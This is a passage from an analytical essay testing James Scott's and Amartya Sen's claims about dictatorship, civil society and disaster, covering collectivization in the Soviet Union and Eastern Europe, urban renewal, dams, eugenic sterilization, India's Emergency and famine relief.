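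The revolts worked for a few months. In March 1930 Stalin halted the campaign and blamed local officials for the violence. By official figures, which included many farms that existed only on paper, the share of peasant households in collective farms fell from more than half at the start of that month to less than a quarter by the summer. The government then resumed the campaign. It taxed those who stayed out and deported well over a million people as kulaks, the party's word for rich peasants. Merl argues that the word was useful because it was vague, so officials could apply it to anyone who refused to join. By 1937 more than nine in ten households belonged to collective farms, and millions of people had died in the famine of 1932–33.

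Peasants could not turn the retreat into a lasting concession, probably because they had no organization beyond the village. Kommunismusgeschichte's *The Peasant Union Movement* describes earlier peasant unions that governed large rebel areas between 1919 and 1921, including Tambov province and parts of Siberia, and disappeared when the Bolsheviks crushed the rebellions. In 1930 a village could drive out an official, but it could not agree on terms with villages in the next province or hold the government to a promise. Stalin could resume collectivization once the disorders died down.

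Bulgaria went through the same sequence twenty years later. About half of its peasant farms had joined collectives by the end of 1950, when uprisings grew serious enough to threaten the government. According to Merl, the party halted the campaign on Stalin's advice, its leaders blamed lower officials, and many collective farms fell apart. The party resumed collectivization in 1956 under pressure from Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, and finished it in 1958. In both countries, revolt delayed collectivization but did not stop it.

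### Poland and Yugoslavia

Poland's Communists began later and more cautiously. Their leader, Władysław Gomułka, wanted to change farming gradually, and in 1948 his rivals used this to remove him. In *Collectivization of Agriculture in Poland (1948-1956)*, Kaliński (1988) reports that their plan for 1949 covered only 1 percent of farms and that joining was supposed to be voluntary. But district officials, he writes, competed to set up the most collectives, using extra taxes, illegal fines, threats to relatives' jobs and arrests. Merl reports that at the beginning of 1953, 254,000 Polish peasants were in prison or had received some other punishment. Poland therefore had a coercive state and a high-modernist plan, though its rulers used much less violence than Stalin had.

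At its peak in June 1956, Poland's collectivization campaign had put only 11.2 percent of the peasants' arable land into 9,975 collective farms. That February, the party still planned to reach 25 to 30 percent by 1960. Then its authority broke down. Workers in Poznań rioted in June, Gomułka returned to power in October, and the party condemned the campaign for lowering farm output. Peasants had dissolved three-quarters of the collectives by mid-November, and 1,534 remained at the end of the year. Time's *Poland Free Farming* later put collectives at about 1 percent of farmland and state farms at about 12 percent. The party ruled Poland until 1989 but never attempted a similar campaign again.

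Yugoslavia gave up sooner, without a revolt on the Soviet scale. Its leader, Josip Broz Tito, began collectivizing in 1945 and expected support from the peasants, many of whom had fought in the partisan movement. In 1948 Stalin accused him of underestimating the kulaks, and Yugoslavia split from the Soviet bloc, but Tito's government continued collectivizing anyway. Centrih's *The Demise of Collectivization in Slovenia* cites two estimates of the collectives' share of arable land, 23.6 percent in 1951 from the historian Melissa Bokovoy and 18.48 percent in 1952 from Dragan Veselinov. Centrih suspects that Bokovoy's totals include forests and pasture, so Veselinov's estimate is probably safer. Both are well above Poland's share.

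Yugoslav law let members leave collective farms after three years. In Slovenia, the part of Yugoslavia that Centrih studied, most members had joined in 1949 and still owned their land, and in the spring of 1952 they began leaving in large numbers. Slovenia had 381 collectives in 1951 and 43 in 1954. The authorities could have changed or ignored the law, but they let people go because the collectives did worse than private farms and because peasants and local officials were resisting. Yugoslavia stopped collectivizing in 1953 and remained a one-party state.

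### Rival explanations

Events in Moscow explain part of the difference. Arrests across Eastern Europe peaked in the winter of 1952–53 under pressure from Stalin. He died that March, and in June the new Soviet leaders told Hungary and East Germany to stop forcing peasants into collectives and to release those in prison. Kaliński traces the slowdown in Poland from 1954 to doubt and confusion among officials after Stalin's death. Hungary's collectives also fell apart in 1956, yet its government had completed collectivization by 1961. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising, whereas Gomułka stayed in power in Poland and openly defied Khrushchev over farming. Yugoslavia had stopped taking orders from Moscow years earlier. Collectivization ended for good in Poland and Yugoslavia, the two countries whose leaders could refuse Soviet demands, which suggests that state coercion varied at least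 as much as the strength of civil society.

The slow pace of the Polish campaign also mattered. Soviet officials claimed that more than half of all households had joined collectives within months, while only about 6 percent of Polish family farms had joined after seven years. Country Studies' *From Stalinism to the Polish October* credits the Polish party with carefully limiting the pace. A slow campaign gave peasants less reason to revolt and left most of them outside the collectives when Stalin died. But the pace was slow partly because the older villages kept refusing party leaders' demands for faster results.

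Those villages still had the Catholic Church, the largest institution the Communist party had not brought under control. The party had already destroyed the legal peasant party after rigged elections in 1947, as Communist Crimes recounts, and had broken most of the armed underground. Priests spoke out against collectivization, and the party attacked them for it. Merl describes women praying in the fields, singing religious songs and walking out of meetings. Soviet villagers could use similar tactics, but the government was closing their churches during the 1930 campaign, so the difference was how much of the church survived as an institution.

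But the Church cannot explain why collectivization went further in some parts of Poland than in others. By mid-1956 collectives held over 40 percent of the land in the western provinces of Szczecin and Wrocław, but only 1 to 3 percent in the old villages around Cracow, Warsaw, Lublin, Łódź and Kielce. The western provinces were mostly Catholic too, but they had belonged to Germany until 1945, and their farmers were mainly settlers from elsewhere who had recently received land from the state. In the older villages, families had inherited their farms and had known one another for generations. Merl finds the same contrast in East Germany, where farmers with inherited land seldom joined collectives and those who had just received land often did.

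This comparison is the best evidence that the strength of a society matters separately from the state, because the same party ruled both regions. But the regions also differed in other ways. Western farms were larger, some settlers had already been farming jointly, and officials used some of their worst methods in the northwest. In the northwestern district of Drawsko, they imposed illegal taxes and fines and detained people unlawfully on a large scale.

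In Szczecin province only 17 of 725 collectives survived 1956, while in Kielce province about half did. If the settlers had joined because they liked collective farming, more of their farms should have lasted. More likely they joined because they were less able to refuse, and left as soon as refusing became safe. Strong village ties therefore seem to have affected how much pressure people could withstand, rather than whether they wanted the plan.

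### Everyday resistance

Most peasants resisted without rioting. Scott had described this kind of resistance in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), his earlier study of a Malaysian rice-farming village. Poor villagers seldom confronted landlords or officials. Instead, they dragged their feet, pilfered, evaded demands, pretended not to understand, and agreed to instructions that they then ignored. Scott calls this everyday resistance. Unlike Jane Jacobs's public campaigns against New York's planners, it needs no leader, meeting or legal right to protest. Each act is small and easy to deny, but together they can ruin a policy.

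There was a great deal of resistance within Polish collectives. Kaliński reports that in 1954 one-third of members did not work the required hundred days. They put their effort into the small private plots they could keep, where they had 30 percent more cattle and 40.5 percent more pigs than the collectives did, and they often fed these animals with the collective's fodder. Some officials met their targets only on paper, by founding collectives of teachers and office staff, which had nobody to work the land. Collectives produced about 14 percent less per hectare than private farms, partly because of resistance, but also because they had fewer workers and received poor service from the state's tractor stations.

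Carrying out a plan for a whole countryside takes clerks to record who owns what, soldiers and police to enforce orders, and farmers to plant and harvest. Rulers cannot watch all of these people, who know local conditions better than their superiors do. Manning notes that in 1928 one political police officer often covered two or three rural counties, so the police depended on local Communists to collect grain. Many of those Communists hesitated, and some asked for higher grain prices instead. The party's leadership banned further discussion of prices, threatened to dismiss officials whose collections did not improve, and sent senior men with the power to overrule them. Rulers can do this only if they have loyal people to send, though a government that replaced its staff with AI systems might need far fewer loyal people.

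In Yugoslavia, some of the resistance to collectivization came from the party's own members. Centrih studied the area around Ig, a settlement near Ljubljana, where one village of 82 people had about 35 party members. The party initially expected the most serious resistance to come from rich peasants, but by the end, at least in Ig, it also faced opponents among its own members, war veterans and local officials. Prominent local figures told a party commission investigating the area in 1952 that a Communist in Ig could succeed "only if he is a hypocrite". All five collectives in the area had vanished by 1953. Centrih warns that much of the trouble came from quarrels between former partisans that had little to do with farming. Even so, the party could not easily coerce these villages when so many of its members lived in them.

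Everyday resistance such as working slowly puts pressure on a government that needs the harvest, but only if the government is unwilling to take the food anyway and let the growers go hungry. *The Agrarian "Strike" of 1932-33* (Penner 1998) treats peasants' resistance on Soviet farms in those years as a strike that the famine of 1933 broke. Stalin was willing to let growers go hungry, while Polish and Yugoslav rulers, for whatever mixture of reasons, were not.

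### Civil society and the rise of the Nazis

A strong civil society can resist the state, but its clubs and associations can also help an authoritarian party grow. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) compared how many associations 229 German towns and cities had for their size between the world wars with how quickly people there joined the Nazi Party. These were ordinary associations, such as bowling clubs, choirs and animal breeders' groups.

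Where the density of associations was one standard deviation higher, people joined the Nazi Party at least 15 percent faster. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between a typical town and one with more clubs than five-sixths of the others. Towns with more party members also later gave the Nazis more votes. Because the comparison is between existing towns, some other feature of towns with many clubs might explain part of the difference. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that associations protect democracy simply by existing.

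The effect depended on political stability. Satyanath and colleagues found no link between clubs and faster party entry in German states with more stable governments. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the link was "small and insignificant" in Prussia, which scored high on stability, but "highly significant" in unstable states elsewhere. The researchers interpret this to mean that a stable, functioning democracy kept the harmful side of social networks in check.

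Germany does not refute Scott, because after taking power in 1933 the Nazis abolished the independent trade unions and brought most other associations under party control. The society that faced the dictatorship's later projects had therefore lost much of its ability to organize. But its associations had earlier helped to bring the dictatorship about, so the number of associations is a poor measure of the protection Scott had in mind. That protection seems to depend on whether people can organize independently of their rulers and are willing to use that power against them.

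### One cause or two?

There is a good case for treating a coercive state and a weak civil society as a single cause, because dictators deliberately destroy rival organizations. The Bolsheviks did this to the peasant unions, the Polish Communists to the peasant party, and the Nazis to the trade unions. If dictators always succeeded equally well, a weak civil society would just be a result of dictatorship, and listing it separately would add nothing to the explanation.

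Collectivization did not succeed equally well everywhere. The Polish party faced much stiffer resistance in villages with old families and inherited land than among the western settlers. In Slovenia, peasants who still owned their land could leave the collectives, and local officials did little to stop them. Each country had a single ruling party, so dictatorship alone cannot explain these differences within them. State coercion and a weak civil society are separate causes, but they interact. When a society can resist, rulers need more force to impose their plans, and the outcome depends on how much they are willing and able to use.

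Scott's stronger claim, that a full-fledged disaster requires a prostrate civil society, is harder to settle. More than 2.5 million people resisted the Soviet state, and the disaster happened anyway. If that means Soviet society was able to resist, Scott is wrong. He could answer that by 1930 peasants had lost the organizations that might have made their defiance effective. That answer is fairly convincing if we judge a society's capacity to resist beforehand, by which independent organizations still exist and how far they reach. By that standard, the Polish countryside of 1949 was only somewhat better off than the Soviet countryside of 1929, since it had a Church but no peasant party. The outcomes differed much more, probably in large part because Stalin died and Gomułka returned to power.

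## Have elected governments caused planning disasters of their own?

The famines in China and the Soviet Union and the forced moves in Tanzania all happened under dictators, so they cannot show whether planning disasters require a dictatorship. Elected governments have also emptied neighbourhoods, flooded valleys and sterilized people against their will. Many of the officials responsible had the faith in experts that Scott calls high modernism.

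### Urban renewal in American cities

American urban renewal began with a promise of better housing. Under the Housing Act of 1949, a city could apply for federal money to buy up a run-down district, move the residents out, demolish the buildings and sell the land to public agencies or private developers. Pfau, Hochfelder and Sewell, in *The History and Harm of Federal Urban Renewal Policy*, estimate that the program had displaced about 1.35 million people by mid-1971. The federal government spent more than $13 billion on the program, but only 0.4 percent of project costs between 1950 and 1966 went to relocation.

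More than half of the families displaced by urban renewal were nonwhite, at a time when the country was about 87 percent white. University of Richmond (2017) researchers found that families of color made up 74 percent of the more than 8,600 families Baltimore displaced. In Newark, which was 34 percent Black in 1960, 77 percent of the people displaced were Black, according to Newark Changing's *How many Black and non-White peoples were displaced by urban renewal*. The writer James Baldwin said in 1963 that urban renewal meant "Negro removal".

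Segregation made Black districts easy to target and left their residents few places to go, because landlords and sellers elsewhere would not take them. Banks seldom lent in Black neighbourhoods, so many families bought homes on contracts under which the seller kept the title until the last payment. When a city seized such a house, it compensated the seller, who was the owner on record. The economist Anthony Downs told a Senate committee in 1968 that fewer than half of contract buyers had received any reimbursement. A land register that left out the people paying for the houses is a good example of what Scott calls a state simplification.

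The economists Collins and Shester, in *Slum Clearance and Urban Renewal in the United States*, estimate that the program raised cities' incomes, property values and population, and that changes in who lived there do not explain the gains. But these are citywide averages that include people who moved in later and leave out people who left, so the families who had to move could still have suffered heavy losses.

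Congress responded slowly. Researchers testified that displaced families were paying more for housing, a 1964 Census survey confirmed it, and Congress raised payments that year. In 1970 it passed a law offering homeowners up to $15,000 and low-income tenants up to $4,000. *The Fate of Displaced Persons and Families* credits the controversy with moving the program away from relying heavily on demolition. The Nixon administration ended the program in 1974. By then most of the damage was done, and nobody compensated the earlier victims.

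The information effect of democratic feedback therefore worked reasonably well, but the incentive effect was weak, probably because mayors expected higher tax revenue from the cleared land and because the people they had displaced no longer lived in one district where they could vote together. Many Black southerners could not vote at all until 1965.

### Two New York expressways

Highways also displaced people, perhaps faster than urban renewal did by the mid-1960s, although Pfau and colleagues warn that the federal data are incomplete. Robert Moses planned two expressways in New York with very different outcomes. He never won an election. He held a dozen appointed posts at once, but he needed elected officials to approve his routes.

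In December 1952 about 1,500 families along one mile of the Cross Bronx Expressway's planned route, in the Bronx neighbourhood of East Tremont, received letters telling them to leave within 90 days. Most were Jewish tenants with modest incomes. Robert Caro tells their story in *The Power Broker* (1974), his biography of Robert Moses. Led by a housewife named Lillian Edelstein, the residents formed an association, lobbied officials, and found engineers who drew a route about two blocks away that would have destroyed far fewer homes. Robert Wagner promised to support them while he was running for mayor in 1953, but gave way to Moses after he won. The city's Board of Estimate, whose members were all elected officials, approved the original route.

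The Lower Manhattan Expressway would have crossed the island on an elevated road through what are now SoHo and Little Italy, displacing about 2,000 families and 800 businesses. Its best-known opponent was Jane Jacobs, a journalist who argued in *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961) that old, crowded streets that mixed homes and shops worked better than the orderly ones planners designed. Scott uses her as his main critic of high-modernist cities. She had already helped to keep a road out of Washington Square Park and urban renewal out of her part of Greenwich Village. With a local priest, Gerard La Mountain, she united residents, shopkeepers, artists and politicians in one committee. The Board of Estimate rejected the expressway in December 1962, but its supporters revived it. Police arrested Jacobs at a public hearing in 1968, and Mayor John Lindsay dropped the plan in 1969.

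Both neighbourhoods had votes, newspapers and an organized opposition, so three other differences probably explain why one lost and the other won. Moses was near the height of his power in 1953 but had lost most of his posts by 1968. The Manhattan opponents included business and property owners, who had more influence than tenants. They also had more time. East Tremont's fight lasted about two years, while Manhattan's lasted most of a decade, during which New Yorkers could see what the Bronx expressway had done.

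Jacobs's victory was not typical. Atlanta Studies' *Reassessing Urban Renewal in Atlanta and Beyond* notes that urban renewal consisted of thousands of projects, in small towns as well as large cities, that got far less attention.

### Brasília and India's dams

Brazil's president Juscelino Kubitschek won a free election in 1955 but could not stand for a second consecutive term, so he wanted his new capital to be too far along for a successor to abandon. He inaugurated Brasília in April 1960, less than four years after work started. The planners had to hurry because of the electoral calendar, and more time might have led to a better plan.

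The architects Lúcio Costa and Oscar Niemeyer gave Brasília separate zones for government, housing and shopping, and almost none of the street life of older Brazilian towns. They provided no permanent homes for the tens of thousands of workers who built it, because the government expected them to leave. The workers stayed, occupied land, and organized until the authorities granted them legal towns some distance from the centre. By 1980 about three-quarters of the district's population lived outside the planned city. Brazil did not let illiterate adults vote until 1985, so many of the builders could not have voted against Kubitschek's party, but they could still organize and force a change in the plan. The lasting problems were debt, inflation and long journeys to work.

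India's dams did much more harm, under a government that faced regular elections. After independence in 1947, India built thousands of large dams to irrigate farms and generate electricity. Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, told villagers about to lose their land that if they had to suffer, they should suffer for the good of the country. No government kept a reliable count of the people displaced, but in 2000 the World Commission on Dams, an independent international body, cited estimates for India ranging from 16 to 38 million. Members of officially recognized tribes were about 8 percent of the population but perhaps 40 percent of those displaced.

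The best-known resistance was to the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river. Medha Patkar and other activists organized marches, hunger strikes and lawsuits. The World Bank, which was helping to pay for the dam, commissioned a review that strongly criticized the resettlement plans, and its loan ended in 1993. India's Supreme Court stopped construction in 1995, then allowed it to resume in 2000. The campaign won some families better compensation but did not stop the dam, which Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated in 2017.

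In *Dams* (2007), the economists Esther Duflo and Rohini Pande found that Indian dams raised farm output and reduced poverty in downstream districts, while poverty rose in the districts where the dams stood. A politician who built a dam could therefore expect to gain more votes than he lost.

### Eugenic sterilization

Eugenics was the belief that governments should improve the population by controlling who had children, and many educated people in the early twentieth century thought it was sound science. More than thirty American states passed laws that let officials sterilize people they considered "feeble-minded", mentally ill or otherwise unfit. Doctors sterilized at least 60,000 people under these laws, mostly between the 1920s and the 1960s.

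The courts might have protected the people these laws targeted, but in 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one and allowed the state to sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution. Officials had classed both Buck and her baby daughter as feeble-minded, though the daughter later made the honour roll at school.

Sweden had similar laws from 1934 to 1975, mostly under Social Democratic governments that were building a welfare state. Doctors there carried out about 63,000 sterilizations, more than nine in ten of them on women. Some of the women wanted the operation, while others agreed to it to leave an institution or get an abortion. A government commission later estimated that about 21,000 people had been forced. The practice was never secret, but it became a scandal only in 1997, when the journalist Maciej Zaremba wrote about it in the newspaper *Dagens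 Nyheter*. In 1999, parliament agreed to compensate victims.

Germany adopted the same policy under a dictatorship. A 1933 law, partly modelled on American ones, led to the sterilization of about 400,000 people in twelve years, in a country with roughly half the population of the United States. From 1939 the Nazis also murdered more than 200,000 disabled people and psychiatric patients. American and Swedish eugenicists held many of the same beliefs, but their governments never carried out such killings. Democracy may well have protected people in American and Swedish institutions from murder, though it did not protect them from sterilization.

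### India's Emergency

India is the closest thing to an experiment on Scott's claim, because it had an elected government and a free press, suspended both for 21 months, and then restored them. Its official population programme continued throughout.

In June 1975 a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice, and she risked losing office. On 25 June she declared a state of emergency. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) reports that the police arrested 676 politicians that night and that, by Amnesty International's estimate, the government jailed 140,000 people without trial during the emergency. The government also censored the press, banned strikes and public meetings, and postponed elections.

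For years the government had paid people to accept sterilization, and since the mid-1960s it had given each state an annual target. In April 1976 a new population policy allowed states to make sterilization compulsory. Gandhi's son Sanjay, who held no government office, toured the states and pressured their chief ministers. Teachers, tax collectors and police officers received quotas of people to bring in, and those who fell short could lose their pay or their jobs. Sur (2022) adds in *The Legacy of Authoritarianism in a Democracy* that some citizens had to show a sterilization certificate to get housing, irrigation water or subsidized food.

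India's statistics ministry publishes the yearly totals in MoSPI's *Achievements of Family Planning Programme*. Each year runs from April to March.

| Year | Men | Women | Total | Political conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–73 | 2,613,000 | 509,000 | 3,122,000 | Elected government, free press |
| 1973–74 | 403,000 | 539,000 | 942,000 | Elected government, free press |
| 1974–75 | 612,000 | 742,000 | 1,354,000 | Elected government, free press |
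| 1975–76 | 1,438,000 | 1,231,000 | 2,669,000 | Emergency from June 1975 |
| 1976–77 | 6,199,000 | 2,062,000 | 8,261,000 | Emergency, with the new policy |
| 1977–78 | 188,000 | 761,000 | 949,000 | New elected government |
| 1983–84 | 661,000 | 3,871,000 | 4,532,000 | Elected government, free press |

In September 1976, doctors sterilized more than 1.7 million people, about as many as in an average year of the previous decade. Officials far exceeded their targets in some places. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025), Delhi reported 138,517 sterilizations against a target of 29,000, and Madhya Pradesh reported just over a million against a target of 267,500. Kerala, in the south, fell slightly short of its target.

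The programme is a clear example of Goodhart's law. The goal was fewer births, but officials' pay depended on the number of operations, so they sterilized people who were unlikely to have more children anyway. The Shah Commission, which the next government set up to investigate abuses, received reports of 110,701 sterilized people who should not have been eligible, including unmarried people, people over 55 and people with fewer than two children. Pelras and Renk found that birth rates fell in every state between the early and late 1970s, but no faster in states that had sterilized more couples.

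The commission also received reports of deaths following sterilization, 1,774 by the ministry's count and 1,690 by Pelras and Renk's. Both counts are incomplete because they depend on families coming forward. In a survey that Sur cites, 72 percent of people sterilized during the drive said government officials had influenced them to accept, and only 19 percent said they had decided for themselves.

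In January 1977 Gandhi unexpectedly called an election for March. Weiner (1977), in *The 1977 Parliamentary Elections in India*, argues that she expected to win because the government did not know how unpopular it was. Censorship had kept information from both the government and the public. The press had reported large, enthusiastic crowds for Sanjay, and nobody could safely print anything else.

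Once the campaign began, newspapers could report what had happened in the villages. More than half of the election coverage mentioned the family-planning programme, according to a historical account in Bet On It's *India, 1977*. The cabinet closed the sterilization camps and rejected a Maharashtra state bill that would have made sterilization compulsory for some parents. The prospect of an election and a few weeks of open reporting were enough to stop the drive before anyone had voted.

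Within days of the announcement, four opposition parties, most of whose leaders had just left jail, formed a single party to fight the six-week campaign. Students and lawyers' associations campaigned for the new party. Gandhi's Congress party won 153 of 542 seats and lost power for the first time since independence. It kept only two seats in the Hindi-speaking north, where the sterilization drive had been harshest, but won almost everywhere in the four southern states, which had mostly escaped the drive. Pelras and Renk find that Congress lost the most seats in the states that had exceeded their sterilization targets by the widest margins. Southern voters had also lost their civil liberties, but most did not punish the government for it.

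The comparison is imperfect. Sterilizations passed three million in 1972–73 because an elected government offered larger payments at mass camps, so totals could rise and fall sharply without any change in the political system. The Emergency was ten months old when the new policy began, which suggests that Sanjay Gandhi's influence mattered as well as the suspension of elections. Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package* traces some of the coercion to policies from before 1975. But no elected Indian government has come close to the 1976–77 total or to sterilizing six million men in a year. The increase was far too large and too closely timed to the Emergency for cash payments to explain it.

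The return of elections did not end the programme for good. Voters brought Gandhi back to power in January 1980, and by 1983–84 the yearly total of sterilizations was above four and a half million, with women accounting for 85 percent. States kept their targets until 1996. Gulf News' *A population control policy stuck in the past* reports that poor women still sometimes died at mass camps, including more than a dozen in the state of Chhattisgarh in 2014. The memory of the Emergency made officials more cautious about sterilizing men. In 2020 a state government threatened to stop paying health workers who missed a male sterilization target, but withdrew the order after critics compared it to 1976.

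The Emergency also damaged trust in public health. Pelras and Renk compared children born before and after it in the same families and villages. Children born afterward were about 14 percentage points less likely to receive any vaccine in a state that carried out twice its target number of sterilizations than in a state that only met its target. Researchers disagree about how long the political damage lasted. Sur finds that it hurt Congress in elections up to 2019. Pelras and Renk find that the link between coercion and the Congress vote was strong in 1977 and then disappeared, except perhaps in 1989, which fits better with Gandhi's quick return to office.

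### People who could not vote

Elected governments have often ruled people abroad who could not vote for them, as Britain did in its African colonies. In 1947, when cooking fat was short at home, Britain's Labour government began a scheme to clear 3.2 million acres of bush in East and Central Africa and grow groundnuts (peanuts) with modern machinery. Most of the land was in Tanganyika, the mainland of present-day Tanzania. The planners had surveyed the land, much of it from the air, in only about nine weeks. Roots wrecked the bulldozers, the soil at the main site set hard in the dry season, and the rains were unreliable. The opposition in Parliament and the British press attacked the waste, and the government abandoned the scheme in 1951 after losing about £36 million. The people of Tanganyika had no vote, but British taxpayers did and bore most of the loss, which probably explains why the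 scheme ended within four years.

The strategic hamlets in South Vietnam hurt people who had no such influence. In 1962 President Ngo Dinh Diem began moving farmers into fortified villages to separate them from Communist guerrillas, with money and advice from the United States. In the first operation, soldiers forced most of the families to move and burned their old houses. Officials soon competed to report progress, and by mid-1963 they claimed that more than eight million people lived in the hamlets, many of which hardly existed. The programme collapsed after army officers killed Diem that November. Diem had won rigged elections and his government was authoritarian, but the elected government of the United States paid for the programme.

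Kenya is the hardest case for Scott. During the war against the Mau Mau uprising, the British colonial government moved more than a million people, most of them Kikuyu, into about 800 guarded villages in 1954 and 1955, and hunger and disease followed. The demographer John Blacker estimated in 2007 that the war caused about 50,000 excess deaths, half of them among children under ten. The villages did not cause all of these deaths, but the deaths occurred under a government that answered to an elected Parliament. Labour members of Parliament repeatedly raised the abuses, but the emergency lasted until 1960.

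### Which disasters needed a dictator?

Sorting the cases by the three grades of harm shows where elected governments did the most damage.

| Grade of harm | Case | Scale | Could the people harmed vote the government out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass death | Guarded villages in Kenya | About 50,000 excess deaths in the war as a whole | No |
| Displacement or bodily harm | American urban renewal | About 1.35 million people | Mostly, but many Black southerners could not before 1965 |
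| | Cross Bronx Expressway | About 1,500 families along one mile | Yes |
| | Indian dams | 16 to 38 million people | Yes |
| | Eugenic sterilization | At least 60,000 people in the United States, about 21,000 by force in Sweden | Often not, because many were in institutions |
| | India's Emergency | 8.3 million sterilizations in 1976–77, many under pressure | Not until March 1977 |
| | Strategic hamlets | Millions of people, though officials exaggerated | No |
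| Costly failure | Brasília | Debt, inflation and poor housing | Only if they could read and write |
| | Groundnut scheme | About £36 million | British taxpayers could, Tanganyikans could not |

Scott's claim fails for displacement and bodily harm. India's dams displaced several times as many people as Nyerere's villages did, under elected governments and in a country with many independent organizations. The families in East Tremont had votes, a free press and a well-run association, and they still lost their homes. The claim can't be rescued by calling a state authoritarian towards the people it harmed because they could not stop it. Nobody who is forced to move was able to stop it, so the claim would be true of every forced move by definition and could not explain why any of them happened.

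The claim that planning disasters require authoritarian power holds for mass death, provided that a government is judged by its power over the people it rules. None of these elected governments killed many thousands of its own voters by carrying out a plan. Kenya is an exception only if the elected Parliament in London made the colonial government democratic. That government could detain Kenyans without trial, and they could not remove it, so it was authoritarian in the sense used here. A country can therefore be democratic for some of the people it rules and not for others.

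The evidence that elected governments stop planning disasters quickly is weaker than it looks, because few of them have tried anything as dangerous as taking a poor country's harvest before measuring it. Elections may prevent mass death mainly by discouraging politicians from attempting such plans. If so, the record is little guide to how quickly a democracy would stop one that had already begun. India's sterilization drive ended within weeks once an election was due, but Indira Gandhi had chosen the date herself because she expected to win.

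## Do elections and a free press prevent famine?

Famine is a better test of democratic feedback than planning disasters are, because poor countries with every kind of government have faced droughts, floods and failed harvests. Sen thought that no democracy had ever had a famine.

### What Sen claimed

In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, Sen (1999) wrote that no substantial famine had ever occurred "in any independent and democratic country with a relatively free press". In his book *Development as Freedom*, published the same year, he wrote that there had never been a famine "in a functioning multiparty democracy".

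The qualifiers narrow the claim considerably. "Independent" excludes colonies such as British India, and Sen also excludes Ireland in the 1840s, which he describes as under alien rule although it sent members to the British Parliament. "Relatively free press" excludes elected governments that censor the news, and "substantial" excludes famines with small death tolls. "Functioning" is the vaguest qualifier. If a democracy can be judged not to have been functioning because it let a famine happen, no famine could count against the claim.

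Sen argued that famines are easy to prevent. They mostly kill poor people who have lost the income they need to buy food, and a government can replace that income by hiring them for public works. In his view, people starve in large numbers because their government did not make a serious effort to prevent it. A government that faces elections, opposition parties and independent newspapers "cannot help but make such an effort", he wrote. His examples are India in 1973 and Botswana and Zimbabwe in the early 1980s, all poor countries that avoided famine during severe droughts.

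In a lecture in the early 1980s, Sen said that newspapers help by "making the facts known and forcing the challenge to be faced". Democratic feedback thus informs a government and gives it an incentive to act. In 1959 Mao had the information but lacked that incentive to act on it.

### Bengal in 1943

As a child in British India, Sen saw the Bengal famine, which killed up to three million people in and after 1943. Japan had conquered Burma in 1942 and cut off its rice exports, and a cyclone and a crop disease had damaged the harvest. Wartime spending also drove up the price of rice much faster than rural wages.

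The colonial government used its wartime powers to restrict reporting on the hunger, and British-owned newspapers mostly kept quiet about it. On 22 August 1943 Ian Stephens, the editor of one of these papers, the Calcutta daily *The Statesman*, printed photographs of people starving in the city's streets. More pictures and angry editorials followed. Large-scale relief came only that autumn. Lord Wavell became viceroy in October, visited Calcutta soon afterward and ordered the army to help distribute food.

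Officials had known for months that people were starving. The previous viceroy had asked London for grain, and the war cabinet had turned down most of his request. These men can't have learned much from the photographs in *The Statesman*, but the public in India, Britain and the United States did, and officials had to care about public opinion during the war. The newspaper therefore mainly gave officials a reason to act, even though hardly any of the victims could vote. It is hard to know how much difference the coverage made, because a new viceroy arrived two months later and a very good rice crop followed in the winter.

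Bengal also had an elected assembly, and ministers who answered to it ran the province, although only a minority of adults could vote. The ministers had some reason to care about hunger, but they did not control shipping or other provinces' grain. According to Pseudoerasmus' *Markets & Famine*, a blog post on economic history, they publicly blamed merchants and moneylenders for hoarding rice, but a large search found little. An elected government with the right incentive can still fail if somebody else controls the food, which is a good reason for Sen to insist on independence.

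Historians still disagree about whether Bengal had enough rice. Sen thought the harvest was only moderately short and that panic and speculation drove prices disastrously high. Ó Gráda thinks the shortage was real. If traders had been holding back large stocks, he argues, prices should have fallen further when they sold them in 1944, and searches for hoarded rice should have found more. He also points out that many farmers who owned land had to sell it, although high prices alone should have benefited them. He puts much of the blame on officials who blocked the normal trade in grain between provinces.

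The disagreement matters for judging how easily the government could have prevented the famine. If there was enough rice, paying wages to the poor might have been sufficient. If there wasn't, the government would also have had to bring in grain during a war.

### Newspapers and relief in India

One case can't show that newspapers generally make governments more responsive, so the economists Besley and Burgess compared Indian states, whose elected governments run most relief, in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002).

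They began with a model of a politician who wants to be re-elected. Some citizens are vulnerable, meaning that a drought or flood could ruin them, and some of these are hit by a disaster. Voters do not know whether the politician is altruistic and always helps, selfish and never helps, or opportunistic and helps only if it wins votes. A vulnerable citizen who learns that the politician sent relief votes for him, because a selfish politician would not have done so. Those who learn nothing stay at home, and everybody else votes on other issues. The politician wins if

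γσs + (1 − γ)v > ½

where γ is the vulnerable share of the population, σ is the turnout among them, s is the share of them who know about the relief, and v is the politician's support among everyone else, which he cannot predict exactly.

Suppose 40 percent of the population is vulnerable, 60 percent of them turn out, and the politician's support among everyone else is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. If a quarter of the vulnerable know about the relief, he needs more than 73 percent of the others and has a one-in-six chance of winning. If three-quarters know, he needs just over 53 percent and has a two-in-three chance. He therefore has more reason to provide relief where more people will read about it.

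The model also predicts more relief where turnout is higher and elections are closer. A politician who is certain to win or lose gains nothing by helping. The model assumes that the government already knows where people are hungry and that newspapers inform voters about its response. It therefore covers only how the press affects politicians' incentives.

Besley and Burgess tested these predictions on the sixteen largest Indian states from 1958 to 1992. They measured how much cheap grain each state distributed through public ration shops and how much it spent on disaster relief. They compared each state with its own record in other years and allowed for changes that affected the whole country at once.

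When a state's grain harvest fell by 10 percent, public food distribution rose by 1 percent if newspaper circulation was at the median and by 2.28 percent if it was at the 75th percentile. States with more newspaper readers also spent more on relief for the same amount of flood damage. The food result held when Besley and Burgess used only the part of each harvest change predicted by extreme rainfall, so it probably does not come from bad farm policy that both lowered harvests and changed relief.

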